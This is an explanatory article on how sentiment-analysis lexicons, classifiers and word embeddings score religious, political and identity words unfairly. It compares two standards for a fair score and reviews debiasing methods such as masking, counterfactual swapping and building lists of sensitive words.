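# Fairness of sentiment analysis toward religious, political and socially sensitive words across languages

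## Sentiment scores and what makes one unfair

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinion and feeling in text. In its most common form, a program reads a review, post or news story and returns a sentiment score, which is either a label (positive, negative or neutral) or a number for how positive or negative the text is. The field took shape around 2002 with work on customer reviews, where the task is fairly well defined because the writer is judging something they bought. Companies, governments and academics have since applied the same methods to texts about religion, politics and social conflict. In these texts, a program can give a sentence a lower score because of whom it mentions, regardless of what the writer says about them.

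In October 2017, Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* reported how Google's Cloud Natural Language API, a language analysis service for developers, scored short sentences about identity. The API scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). When the journalist Andrew Thompson tested it, "I'm Christian" scored as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as even more positive, and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman also scored as negative, while a statement about being a dog scored as neutral.

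Other outlets then published scores that did not quite agree. Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) gave −0.5 for "I'm a homosexual", −0.1 for "I'm queer", −0.1 for "I'm a jew" and 0.1 for "I'm straight". Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gave −0.4 for "I'm homosexual", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and 0 for "I'm straight". Small differences in wording may account for some of this, and Engadget noted that Thompson had used a fuller version of the service than the free test page. Mashable also found that, shortly after the story came out, the score for "I'm black" had risen from −0.1 to 0.0, while the score for "I'm a jew" had dropped from −0.1 to −0.2. Indiatimes' *Google's AI Is Branding Jews & Homosexuals As Bad People* (2017) nevertheless said that Google seemed to have corrected the bias.

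Google apologised. Motherboard's *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* (2017) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We don't always get it right." The company promised to correct the specific case and improve its models, but declined to explain how it had trained the system.

This evidence is weak. The reporters tried only a handful of sentences on a system that changed during their testing, and −0.1 is the smallest step below zero that a score with one decimal place can show. "I'm Christian" and "I'm a Jew" also differ in grammar, not just religion. "I'm a Sikh" and "I'm a Jew" are a better comparison because they are matched sentences, meaning they are identical except for one word. Neither expresses an opinion about anyone, but one scored above zero and the other below.

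### Three kinds of system

Google's service is a sentiment classifier, one of three kinds of system in use. The three differ in how they score an ordinary sentence such as "The mosque opens at noon". The scores in the example that follows are invented, but the methods are real.

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each with a fixed sentiment score. A program looks up the words of a sentence and averages their scores. Suppose a five-word sentence includes "mosque", which the list scores at −0.3, and the other four words aren't in the list. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) describes two common ways to treat missing words. Ignoring them gives the sentence a score of −0.3, while counting them as neutral divides −0.3 by five and gives −0.06. Either way, the negative score comes entirely from the entry for "mosque", which anyone can find by opening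 the list.

A sentiment classifier is a model trained on labelled texts, such as film or restaurant reviews with good and bad ratings. Words gain positive or negative weight from the words that appear near them. Motherboard explained that "translucent" becomes a positive word if it tends to occur near "good". The sentence about the mosque might score −0.2, but the user can't tell which word is responsible without also running "The library opens at noon" and comparing the scores.

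A prompted model is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, that a user asks in words to judge sentiment. Asked whether the sentence is positive, negative or neutral, it may simply answer "neutral". Such models can also rate single words. *Machine individuality* (2026) had language models rate the words in 14 sets of ratings earlier collected from people, with a total vocabulary of 107,083 words. One set covered valence, the technical name for how positive or negative a word is. A prompted model can therefore produce something very like a lexicon without any person having rated the words.

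Some sentiment systems combine a lexicon with a trained classifier. Mohammad and Turney (2011) report that many leading systems in research competitions used their word list to help set up neural networks. The report appears in *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, the list's home page, which they have updated since 2011. A bad entry in a lexicon can therefore end up inside a classifier, where it is much harder to see.

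### Where a skewed score does harm

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records intangible harm to protected groups from the Google case, but no tangible harm. That seems right, because the case involved a few scores on a test page, and tangible harm starts when somebody acts on the scores.

Content moderation is the most direct case because a score can decide whether a comment stays up. The systems usually measure toxicity, which is closely related to negative sentiment. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, could not tell an adjective used as an identity from the same adjective used as an insult. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, describes abuse detectors that marked any comment containing "gay", "muslim" or "jew" as offensive. Such a filter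 silences people who use those words to describe themselves.

Firms use large-scale media monitoring to track what the public thinks of their brands, and governments can use it to track what citizens think of a policy. *Racial Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Shearer, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes the government use as promising, but only if the tools are free of racial bias. Newspapers also use sentiment analysis. In 2016 the Telegraph published an analysis, based on Mohammad and Turney's lexicon, of how much the two sides in the Brexit referendum appealed to fear in their tweets. If a monitoring tool gives the name of a party or religion a low score, coverage of that group will look more hostile the more often journalists name it.

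Social researchers like lexicons because they need few resources, are easy to inspect, and make errors that tend to cancel out over many texts. Mohammad cites work in which trends computed from a lexicon, averaged over at least hundreds of texts at each point in time, correlated above 0.95 with the true trends. But averaging doesn't remove the error from a wrong score on a word used to select the texts, because that error shifts the scores in the same direction every time. *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025), a study of a decade of posts on X, avoided this by deleting "vaccine", "vaccination" and the names of illnesses from its lexicons before scoring. The researchers had collected the posts by searching for vaccine words, so those entries would have affected nearly every post's score.

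### What a negative score can reflect

Most users of sentiment analysis want the writer's attitude. "The mosque is an eyesore" deserves a negative score because the writer dislikes the building.

The sentence "A gunman attacked the mosque" describes a grim event, but its writer may feel nothing in particular or may be a reporter doing a job. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, gives the example of a speaker called Sarah who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. She could be saddened by it or could be reading the news. Mohammad argues that developers have to decide in advance whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral. Many do not seem to have done so. In his ethics sheet, he observes that a lot of systems measure only how emotional the language is, even when their stated goal is something else. This matters for sensitive words, which are those tied to religion,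 politics, a liberation movement or another contested social matter. Reports about a persecuted group are full of violence, so someone who mistakes their negative scores for attitudes could conclude that the press dislikes the victims.

Words also have connotations, the feelings they carry beyond their literal meaning. "Failure" does not mean sad, as "dejected" does, but English speakers associate it with sadness, just as they associate "party" with pleasure. Such associations are facts about a language community, though they vary from place to place. Mohammad notes that "dating" and "alcohol" may sound much worse in some parts of the world than in others. A word's subject and connotation often coincide, so a low lexicon score for "apartheid" is not by itself a sign of bias.

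The remaining possibility is bias in the system itself. A rater may have made a mistake. Programs that compile a lexicon from raw text assume that a word shares the sentiment of the words around it, so they may score a word as negative because it happened to appear near negative words. Or the training texts may have come from places where people use a group's name mainly to abuse the group.

If enough speakers are prejudiced against a group, the group's name really does have a negative connotation. A system that gives the name a negative score then reflects the speakers' attitudes accurately but treats the group badly. Whether to call that score an error depends on what one thinks the right score would have been.

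### Two standards for the right score

One standard for fairness is that a word that only names a group or creed should be scored as neutral. Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, applied something close to this standard to Mohammad and Turney's NRC Emotion Lexicon, which labels 14,182 English words with emotions based on answers from about 2,000 speakers. They found "lesbian" listed under disgust and sadness and "mosque" under anger, and they argue that both entries are biased.

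Zad and colleagues argue that a general-purpose lexicon should record only the emotions a word carries wherever it occurs, not those it takes on only in certain sentences. A rater who remembers the saying about a woman scorned might connect "woman" with anger, but the connection fits hardly any other use of the word. They also blame the questionnaire, which asked raters how much a word is associated with an emotion but never how much it is not. This encourages people to look for a link. They estimate that simple errors and biases affect a few hundred entries, roughly 5% of the lexicon. That figure is a guess from close reading, not a count, and it includes harmless oddities such as "architecture" under trust.

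The rival standard is that a score should record how speakers perceive the word. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, says this was the explicit aim of the NRC lexicons, and that he asked a large crowd instead of a few experts because there was no correct answer for an expert to know. He asked raters how speakers of the language perceive a word rather than how the raters themselves felt about it. This wording also raised inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent raters give the same labels.

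Mohammad cautions that such scores reflect word associations at the time people gave them, and that these associations change. He adds that crowd workers are not a representative sample of the population. Taking the most frequent answer can erase minority views and make the majority's seem "standard", so he recommends publishing the individual answers too.

Scores in some lexicons are also relative. Raters see four words at a time and choose the most positive and the least positive, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. A word's score depends on how often raters chose it as most positive and how often as least positive. These scores rank words against each other but do not establish where negative begins, and Mohammad states that the midpoint of such a scale does not divide positive words from negative ones. Anyone who wants the name of a religion to be "neutral" in such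 a lexicon first has to define which score counts as neutral.

Mohammad also does not think that an accurate record of perceptions is always fit for use. He writes that some of the human biases in lexicons "may be rather inappropriate", such as low valence scores for certain demographic groups or social categories. He would keep these entries available for people who study prejudice and have everyone else remove them where the task requires it. He concedes that it can be tricky to tell which biases are inappropriate.

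By the neutral standard, listing "mosque" under anger is wrong even if nine in ten speakers connect the word with anger, because that would only show how widespread the prejudice is. By the perception standard, the entry is right as long as most speakers make the connection, so a new survey could overturn it. Whoever ran that survey would also have to decide whose perceptions count. People who pray in a mosque would presumably answer differently from people who know mosques from the news, and in most English-speaking countries a majority vote would discard the worshippers' answers.

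Neither standard works in every case. The perception standard lets a prejudice into the scores if enough people share it. The neutral standard has trouble with politics. Mashable criticized Google's system for giving "White power" a neutral score of 0.0, but in the same article it wanted "I'm a jew" to be scored as neutral. Most readers would surely agree with both judgments. A defender of the neutral standard can reply that "white power" expresses an attitude, whereas "Jew" names a people. That distinction works for slogans, but it is less clear how to score the name of a party or movement that some speakers regard as liberators and others as killers.

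### A definition of unfairness

Much of the disagreement eases once the purpose of the score is clear. A linguist documenting how speakers feel about words needs to record their perceptions, including prejudiced ones. But a program that scores other people's texts should not attribute to writers prejudices they never expressed. For such a program, unfairness can be defined as a systematic gap in scores that the text does not justify.

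The score gap is the average difference in sentiment score between two groups of words or matched sentences:

score gap = average score with sensitive words − average score with control words

A control word matches the sensitive word in frequency, grammar and kind but is not contested. Mashable reported scores of −0.1 for "I'm queer" and 0.1 for "I'm straight", a gap of −0.2. Engadget reported −0.2 for "I'm gay" and 0 for "I'm straight", which is the same gap despite the different score for "I'm straight". Using gaps therefore avoids part of the problem of deciding where neutral lies, but the result still depends on the choice of control word. "Straight" is a natural counterpart to "gay", but one could argue about whether it is uncontested.

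A gap in scores is systematic only if it persists over many sentences and, where the claim concerns a whole religion or political camp, over many words for that group. A system that favours one religion without cause is unfair in the same sense as one that penalises another, so the high score for "I'm a Sikh" needs explaining as much as the low one for "I'm a Jew".

A gap between two sentiment scores is justified only by a difference in the attitudes the texts express or the events they describe. The connotation of a group's name does not justify a gap, no matter how many speakers share it, so a lexicon entry that accurately records that connotation can still produce unfair scores. A system can fairly give "A gunman attacked the mosque" a very low score if it gives "A gunman attacked the library" the same score.

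## How religious and political words get their scores and how these can be corrected

Otherwise identical sentences about a mosque and a library are guaranteed equal scores only if neither word has a score of its own. A word can acquire a score in four ways: people rate it in isolation, a program counts the sentences it appears in, a model learns its meaning from ordinary text, or a classifier learns from labelled examples to associate it with a sentiment. Developers have ways to correct all four, but each correction has drawbacks.

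### Ratings of single words

AFINN is a public sentiment lexicon with scores from −5 to +5. Nielsen (2011), in *AFINN*, writes that he labelled the words by hand between 2009 and 2011. The 2015 version has 3,382 entries, according to Wormer, in *afinn-111*, the page of a software package built on the list. Some of its religious and political entries are:

| Score | Religious words | Political words |
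|---|---|---|
| +4 | miracle | |
| +2 | heaven, salvation | freedom, justice, solidarity |
| +1 | god, jesus, faith, pray | united, authority |
| −1 | myth | strike, demonstration |
| −2 | sin, zealot | protest, rebel, fascist, terrorist |
| −3 | sinful | racism |
| −4 | hell | |

Missing entries cause more trouble than these scores, most of which look sensible individually. AFINN scores "god" and "jesus" but has no entries for "allah", "krishna" or "buddha". A program that adds up the scores and ignores capital letters therefore gives "They sing to Jesus" +1 and "They sing to Krishna" 0. This gap favours Christians even though nobody rated a Hindu word as negative. Similarly, "straight" scores +1, probably because of its other meanings, while "gay" has no entry.

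AFINN also scores words within names. Each mention of Poland's Law and Justice party adds +2 because of "justice", while a mention of its long-time rival, Civic Platform, adds 0. Reports on liberation movements tend to score lower because it is hard to write them without words like "rebel", "protest", "oppressed" and "struggle", which all score −2. Even "The protesters demanded justice", whose writer may well support the protesters, scores −1 because "protesters" (−2) and "demanded" (−1) outweigh "justice" (+2).

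Adding up word scores can even get a judgement backwards. "The imam is a terrorist" scores −2, but "The imam is no terrorist" scores −3, because "no" has a score of −1. Some tools, such as VADER, a widely used program with a lexicon of about 7,500 entries, have rules for negation. But people can use VADER's word list without its rules. GDELT Project's *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* explains that this news-monitoring service adds up VADER's word scores regardless of word order or negation.

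AFINN reflects one man's judgement, but other lexicons use more raters. Socius' *VADER* describes how VADER's makers had ten people rate each word from −4 to +4 and dropped words whose ratings varied widely. They also discarded a worker's whole batch if it strayed too far from ratings they had already validated. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) describes a different check for Mohammad and Turney's NRC Emotion Lexicon. Raters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to pick which of four options was closest in meaning to a word before rating it.

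Such checks catch raters who are careless or don't know the word, but they can't catch a prejudice that most raters share, because those raters agree with one another and pass. Removing words that raters disagree about is more likely to remove those that divide a society, such as the name of a movement that half the raters admire and half fear. The NRC list puts "mosque" under anger and "monk" under trust. Zad and colleagues object to both labels, which passed the same checks.

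Lexicons can also give the wrong score to words with several meanings. Mohammad explains that entries mostly reflect a word's most common sense, which may not be the usual one in a specialised field. In political news, for example, a program may label every mention of the Labour Party as joyful because "party" also means a celebration. Zad and colleagues guess that confusion between parts of speech alone affects several thousand entries in the NRC list, about a third of those with any emotion label.

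Deleting the offending entries or setting them to neutral is easy, but it also removes real information about sentiment. Deleting "justice" gives the two Polish parties equal scores, but "At last there is justice" then loses its positive score. If "terrorist" is deleted, a man's claim that his neighbours are terrorists no longer counts as negative. One precaution is to calculate results with and without the doubtful words. *Two is better than one*, a study of how conclusions depend on the choice of emotion lexicon, presents results from the full NRC list beside results recalculated without political words, so readers can see how much difference those words make.

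Setting a word to neutral is harder in a lexicon with relative scores, such as the NRC VAD Lexicon, which runs from 0 to 1 without a fixed neutral point. Mohammad suggests treating words as negative only below about 0.33 and as positive only above about 0.67. A user could then move a religious word between these thresholds, where it would count as neither. Larger lexicons take more work to correct, however, and *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* reports that the 2025 version covers more than 55,000 English terms.

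Zad and colleagues tried to keep more of the signal by splitting entries by part of speech and comparing them with other emotion lexicons to find labels that looked wrong. The noun "desert", for instance, lost its labels for anger, disgust, fear and sadness and became neutral. They report that the corrected lexicon improved an emotion detection system's performance on sentences from 176 children's fairy tales. This is encouraging for ordinary vocabulary, but such tales rarely mention mosques or political parties, so the test can't show whether the sensitive entries improved.

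Collecting new ratings would preserve more sentiment information than the other corrections, but it would also take the most work. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* advises anyone adding a word to find ten independent people to rate it. A few hundred religious and political words would therefore need several thousand ratings. The new raters may also share the original raters' views.

### Counting co-occurrences

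A program can also score words without asking anyone about them. It takes a collection of sentences already sorted into positive and negative, and counts how often each word occurs in either kind. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word w and a class of sentences c:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

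The word's sentiment score is the difference between two such values:

score(w) = PMI(w, positive) − PMI(w, negative)

The overall frequency of the word, p(w), cancels out in the subtraction. What remains is the word's rate in positive text divided by its rate in negative text:

score(w) = log₂ [ (positive count / size of positive text) / (negative count / size of negative text) ]

Suppose a word occurs 10 times in positive sentences and 30 times in negative ones, and the two sets of sentences are the same size. Its score is log₂(10/30), or about −1.58. A word with equal counts would score 0, and each decrease of 1 in the score means that the word's frequency in negative text relative to positive text doubles. If the negative set were three times as large as the positive one, the same counts of 10 and 30 would give a score of 0.

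The formula does not account for why a word appears in negative sentences. Suppose "mosque" and "library" each occur 20 times in positive sentences and 20 times in negative ones in a news collection, so both score 0. Then a gunman attacks a mosque, and the collection gains 60 negative sentences that mention the mosque. The score for "mosque" falls to log₂(20/80) = −2, even if all 60 sentences were written by people grieving for the victims, while "library" stays at 0. "The mosque opens at noon" then gets a lower score than the same sentence about a library.

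Chance also causes errors. Mohammad warns that any body of text will contain some accidental co-occurrences. A word with one positive and three negative occurrences gets the same score of −1.58 as a word with 10 and 30, though the evidence is much weaker. If a coin toss decided whether each occurrence of a neutral word was positive or negative, the chance of at least three negatives in four occurrences would be 31%, while the chance of at least 30 in 40 would be about one in 900. Names of small religions and new movements are especially prone to this error because they are rare in most collections.

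Lexicons made automatically can be very large. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* lists one from 2013 with 54,129 single words, compiled from tweets with sentiment hashtags. Its scale runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Scores of this kind become infinite when a word occurs only in positive or only in negative texts, unless the developer adds a small amount to every count.

Developers can reduce these errors by requiring a minimum number of occurrences for each word, drawing text from many years and sources, or leaving out coverage of a single dominant event. A minimum count removes the rarest names from the lexicon. Leaving out events requires someone to decide which ones are exceptional, and it isn't clear that any attack counts as exceptional for a group that is attacked often.

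Another option is to compare words only within a topic, for example "mosque" and "library" in crime reports. That would remove much of the effect of the attack, but it leaves less evidence for each comparison. Two lexicons from 2014 on Mohammad's list illustrate how much coverage can shrink when words are scored separately by context. The one for affirmative contexts covers 36,357 single words, and the one for negated contexts covers only 7,592.

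### Word embeddings and pretraining

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often 200 or 300 of them. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. Nobody labels anything as positive or negative at this stage. But if "mosque" often appears in the same kinds of sentences as "bombing", their numbers become more alike. If a developer then trains a sentiment classifier on these numbers with "bombing" labelled as negative, the classifier may lower the score for "mosque" too, even if that word never occurred in the labelled examples.

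Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, measured such associations in seven ready-made English models trained on sources such as Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and large collections of web pages. To compare two religions, he combined the vectors (lists of numbers) for words about Christians, did the same for words about Muslims, and subtracted one result from the other to get an axis with Christians at one end and Muslims at the other. He then calculated where 3,623 words labelled positive or negative in the Harvard General Inquirer, an older sentiment lexicon, fell on this axis. If the labels are unrelated to the words' positions, the correlation between them should be about zero.

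He first tried the method on axes with an obvious good end, such as death to life and dictatorship to democracy, and positive words fell towards life and democracy as expected. On the religious axis, negative words leaned towards the Muslim end. This association was mild to moderate but consistent across the models. On the political axes, negative words leaned towards conservatives and positive words towards liberals in all seven models. Several models also associated a lack of religious faith with negative words.

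Rozado repeated the tests with 16 other sentiment lexicons. The results for Muslims and conservatives held with all of them, and the results from different lexicons had an average correlation of 0.84. The finding about non-believers was weaker. Most lexicons showed a slight association between non-belief and negative words, but a list of only 50 words, which earlier studies of bias in embeddings had used, showed the opposite. Rozado concludes that such short lists can mislead. His choice of words for the ends of the axes seems to matter less. Removing a random quarter of them barely changed the results, and removing three quarters rarely reversed the direction.

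Sentiment lexicons often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, though the first invites sympathy and the second is a criticism. To separate these two kinds of negative association, Rozado compared the political axis with 3,872 pairs of opposites. The conservative end matched words such as "intolerant", "narrowminded" and "uneducated", and the liberal end matched "tolerant", "generous" and "broad-minded". So the negative associations with conservatives did not come only from texts in which conservatives suffer.

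Part of this may come from other meanings of the words, however. "Liberal" also means generous or open-minded, including in texts unrelated to political parties. The axes are also relative, so they show that negative words lie closer to words for Muslims than to words for Christians, but not whether either group would receive a negative sentiment score. And with thousands of words in each test, even a small correlation can be statistically significant. Rozado's result is therefore good evidence that the associations exist and are widespread in English text, but weaker evidence about how much they would change a sentence's score.

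Rozado searched the literature in April 2019 and found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings, of which 26 mentioned gender and none mentioned political orientation. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, argue that embeddings can reveal biases that people don't express openly. This is a problem for a sentiment classifier, which can then attribute to a writer an attitude they never stated.

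One way to correct the scores is to find the direction in the embedding that separates positive words from negative ones, and remove it from the vectors of sensitive words. If s is a unit vector in that direction and v is the vector for "mosque", the corrected vector is v − (v · s)s. This subtracts v's projection onto s, so the corrected vector has no component in the positive or negative direction.

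Sweeney and Najafian have proposed a similar method for demographic words, adversarial training, which uses two competing models. One is trained to adjust the word's vector while preserving its meaning, and the other is trained to predict from the new vector whether the word is positive or negative. Training continues until the second model can no longer predict this well. This can remove sentiment that isn't confined to a single direction, but it takes more work and depends on how good the second model is.

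Either method can damage words whose sentiment belongs to their meaning. Most people would want to correct "Muslim", but "apartheid" loses part of its meaning without its negative associations. Related words such as "imam", "minaret" and "Ramadan" also keep their old vectors unless the developer includes them in the correction, and a sentence about a mosque will often contain one of them. Even a successful correction may not improve the final scores. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reducing bias in embeddings did not help the applications built on them, or made them worse.

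Newer language models, including those that people prompt for a sentiment judgement, compute a different vector for a word in each sentence, so there is no single vector for "mosque" to correct. To change such a model, developers usually have to train it further on altered text, so they use the same repairs as for labelled data.

### Labelled training texts

If an annotator dislikes a political party and marks neutral reports about it as negative, a classifier trained on those labels learns to give the party's name a lower score. A word can also get a lower score when every label is correct. Suppose 80 of the 100 training sentences that mention Muslims describe attacks, and the annotators correctly mark those 80 as negative. A classifier can get most of the 100 right by treating "Muslim" as a negative word. Checking the labels would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the choice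 of sentences.

Masking is the simplest remedy. The developer replaces every name of a religion, party or politician with a neutral placeholder, both in the training data and in each new text to be scored. This prevents the classifier from learning to associate a particular name with positive or negative sentiment, but it also removes information needed to score sentences whose meaning depends on the name. "He is another Hitler" and "He is another Mandela" become identical after masking, although the first is an insult and the second is high praise.

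Swapping keeps the names but is meant to remove their link to the label. For each sentence about one group, the developer adds a copy about another group with the same label. If "Muslim" and "Christian" occur equally often in positive and negative examples, neither word helps the classifier predict the label. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) uses a version of this. A trained classifier scores the original sentence and its copies. If any copy gets a different label, Lohia gives all copies of that sentence the original label and retrains the classifier with them included.

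Religious words are hard to swap one at a time because they come in sets. In Lohia's example, a sentence describes a magnificent statue of Christ in a church, and changing only the name puts a statue of Vishnu in the church. Lohia therefore changes several words together, so that a Christian who visits church becomes a Hindu who visits a temple, and uses grammar checkers and language models to filter out unrealistic results. At the time, Lohia counted only about three papers on religion, compared with 42 on gender and 35 on race.

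Lohia also adds an option to swap words that strongly influence the classifier for their opposites, to produce more changes of label. It turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman" and keeps the original label. This would be risky in sentiment analysis, because a classifier trained on such pairs would learn that politeness and rudeness make no difference. The swap has to leave every word that expresses an opinion unchanged.

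Görge and colleagues tested swapping on real text, and it mostly failed for religion. They used a collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles with about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including 16,725 words that refer to Christianity, 5,416 to Islam, 4,227 to Judaism, 724 to Hinduism and 377 to Buddhism. About 41% of these mentions would have to move from one religion to another to give all five equal shares. The researchers replaced words for overrepresented groups with words for underrepresented ones, and substituted the new sentences for the originals so that the collection would not grow.

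They compared a simple method, which picked the replacement more or less at random, with a careful one, in which a language model usually chose the word and then checked the grammar and facts. One person judged 100 sentences for each:

| | Simple swapping | Careful swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Religious sentences changed | 6,124 | 1,216 |
| Remaining imbalance (originally 41%) | 22% | 38% |
| Correct decisions for religion | 6% | 46% |
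| Correct decisions for gender | 40% | 77% |

The figures for correct decisions include cases where the method rightly left a sentence unchanged, so the share of usable new sentences could be lower. With one judge and 100 sentences, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 6% and 46% is too large to be explained by sampling. Görge and colleagues attribute the contrast with gender to how people write. Writers refer to an engineer in a news story as "he" or "she" whatever the story is about, but they seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters, and then the rest of the sentence usually depends on it.

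The careful method also skips sentences that appear to concern politics or history, because swapping groups in them tends to create falsehoods. This is reasonable for a general language model, which should not learn that Buddhists launched the Crusades. But it leaves a large gap in correcting sentiment scores, because many religious and political words get their negative associations from text about politics and conflict.

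Mentioning each religion equally often also doesn't ensure equal treatment. Islam already had about a fifth of the mentions, almost exactly its equal share, so a method that only balances the number of mentions would do little to change the sentences about Muslims, even if most of them describe attacks. To correct sentiment scores, a developer would need to balance how often each group appears in positive and negative sentences.

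The third approach is to remove biased texts from the training data. Görge and colleagues used one language model to flag possible stereotypes and another to help score their strength, then removed the sentences with the strongest ones. This removed 1,705 of the 21,912 sentences that mentioned a religion, or about 8%. On 134 sentences of real text that people had labelled, the method was right 80% of the time. It had trouble with negated stereotypes, so it may delete sentences that reject a prejudice along with those that express it.

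Filtering toxic text out of training data can also make a model worse at recognising such text. Görge and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened to models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the models also produced less toxic text. A sentiment classifier needs to recognise abuse, so a developer who removes too much could end up with one that scores religious words fairly but fails to detect religious hatred.

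Cleaner data may not produce a fairer model. Görge and colleagues tested this only for gender, by further training three language models on their altered text. The models improved on several bias tests, but in several cases training on unaltered text of the same kind helped as much or more, so much of the apparent gain came from the extra training itself. The two larger models also lost 3.5 and 6.4 percentage points on a test of general ability, while the smallest lost nothing. These were not sentiment classifiers, and gender is the easiest case for swapping, so there is little reason to expect better results for religion.

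### Words that are not on the list

Deleting entries, correcting vectors, masking and swapping all start from a list of sensitive words. Any word not on the list keeps its old score. A developer may correct "Muslim", "Islam" and "mosque" but overlook "masjid", another word for a mosque, or "hijab". The corrected system can then pass a test that uses the same list, while a text by someone who uses the overlooked words still gets a lower score.

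Two carefully made word lists can differ a great deal. Görge and colleagues compiled a list of gender words with the help of GPT-4.1 and checked it by hand. It contained only 96 of the 171 female words on an established list they had checked the same way. They also found that about 30 words per group were enough to measure the balance between men and women in their text, because common words account for most mentions. This finding doesn't apply to correcting scores, because a rare word has its own score, which may not change when the common ones are fixed.

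Görge and colleagues deliberately left some words out of their lists. They excluded personal names because a man called Markus need not be Christian, and they removed "monk" from the Buddhist list because other religions have monks too. These exclusions are sensible for avoiding mistakes in identifying a group. But names can still influence both readers' judgments and classifiers' outputs, so a correction that follows these rules doesn't address any bias that names introduce.

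A developer who masks or neutralises slurs along with respectful names hides real hostility from the system. Exempting slurs preserves evidence of that hostility, but people who use these words for their own group then continue to get low scores. People also change the spelling of slurs to get past filters, so a complete list may soon be incomplete.

A lexicon either has no score for a newly founded party's name or scores the ordinary words in it, as with Law and Justice. FastText, one of the embedding methods that Rozado tested, builds a word's vector from short strings of letters, so it can produce one for a word that was not in its training data. A new name that contains "Islam" will share some of those strings with that word and may carry their associations even after a developer has corrected the vector for "Islam" itself.

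## How linguists build lists of sensitive words

A test can find unfair scores only for the words on its list, and developers who correct a system face the same limit. To build the list, a linguist chooses categories, collects candidate words, fixes the sense of each one, adds variants, finds equivalents in other languages, picks a control word for each entry, and records who decided what and why. The tester then puts each sensitive word and its control into the same sentences and compares the scores.

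In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took words from the texts under study, seven reused earlier lists, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five picked words by hand. Some papers combined several of these methods. Antoniak and Mimno could not always find out why the researchers had chosen their words.

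### Categories and candidates

The choice of categories affects what a test can find. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) used English keyword lists to look for bias in translations by language models. Their religious list has 19 words, including "allah", "church", "torah" and "imam", but none specific to Sikhism. "Hijab", "ramadan", "diwali" and "christmas" are on the cultural list. Their program flagged cultural bias 798 times and religious bias only 24 times. Treating festivals and clothing as cultural is defensible, but moving them to the religious list might have narrowed the difference.

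The simplest way to collect candidates is to count words. Lohia did this with five books: the King James Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon, the Gospel of Buddha and Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Lohia reduced the words to their stems, took the 100 most frequent, dropped the very short ones and ended up with 54 religious words.

The list includes "gita", "varanasi" and "gurudwara" (a Sikh place of worship), although none of the five books is a Hindu or Sikh scripture. These words improve the list, but they can hardly be among the most frequent in the books, so they probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the Wikipedia page on religion that Lohia used to choose replacements. Counting frequent words does explain why the list has "peter", "john" and "samuel", which are common in the Bible but are usually just men's names in a newspaper.

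Lohia's list and the religious list of Sayeedi and colleagues share only ten words, or 14 if singular and plural forms count as the same word. Lohia's list has no words for imams, priests or rabbis, while the other has "imam" and "pastor" but not "priest" or "rabbi". A linguist would count words in the kind of text the system will score, such as news or social media posts, and then ask members of each group which words are missing.

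### Senses, registers and rival names

A frequency count combines all the senses of a word. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had language models write test sentences about social groups, but some of the sentences with "straight" used it in an unrelated sense. One described a strict teacher, and another a boy who went straight to the basketball court after school. A linguist records which sense of a word the list covers and uses sentences that allow only that sense. "The church opens at noon" can only be about a building, while "The church condemned the war" is about an institution.

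Words with the same meaning can also differ in register, or level of formality. *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested how three services translated Korean sentences such as "S/he is kind" into English. Half of the sentences used *kyay*, an informal word for someone of the speaker's age or younger, and half used the more formal *ku salam*, "the person". Neither shows the person's gender. Google's service used a female word in 20% of the informal sentences and in none of the formal ones. For Naver's Papago, a Korean service, the figures were 19% and 0.1%. The paper tested gender in translation, not sentiment, but its results show that a list can mislead if all its words come from one register.

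Some insults become names that people use for themselves. A British newspaper coined "suffragette" to mock campaigners for women's votes, and the campaigners adopted it. "Queer" is still an insult from some speakers and a plain self-description from others. A frequency count would combine the two uses of such a word, but a linguist can list them separately, one with sentences like "I'm queer", which should score as neutral, and the other with sentences that use the word as abuse, which should not.

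Different names for the same people are harder to handle. One newspaper may write "freedom fighters" where another writes "militants" and a third writes "terrorists". Sentences that differ only in these names do not deserve equal scores, because the choice of name often expresses an attitude. "Militant" is the least clear case, since some editors use it to avoid taking sides while the movement's supporters may hear it as a condemnation.

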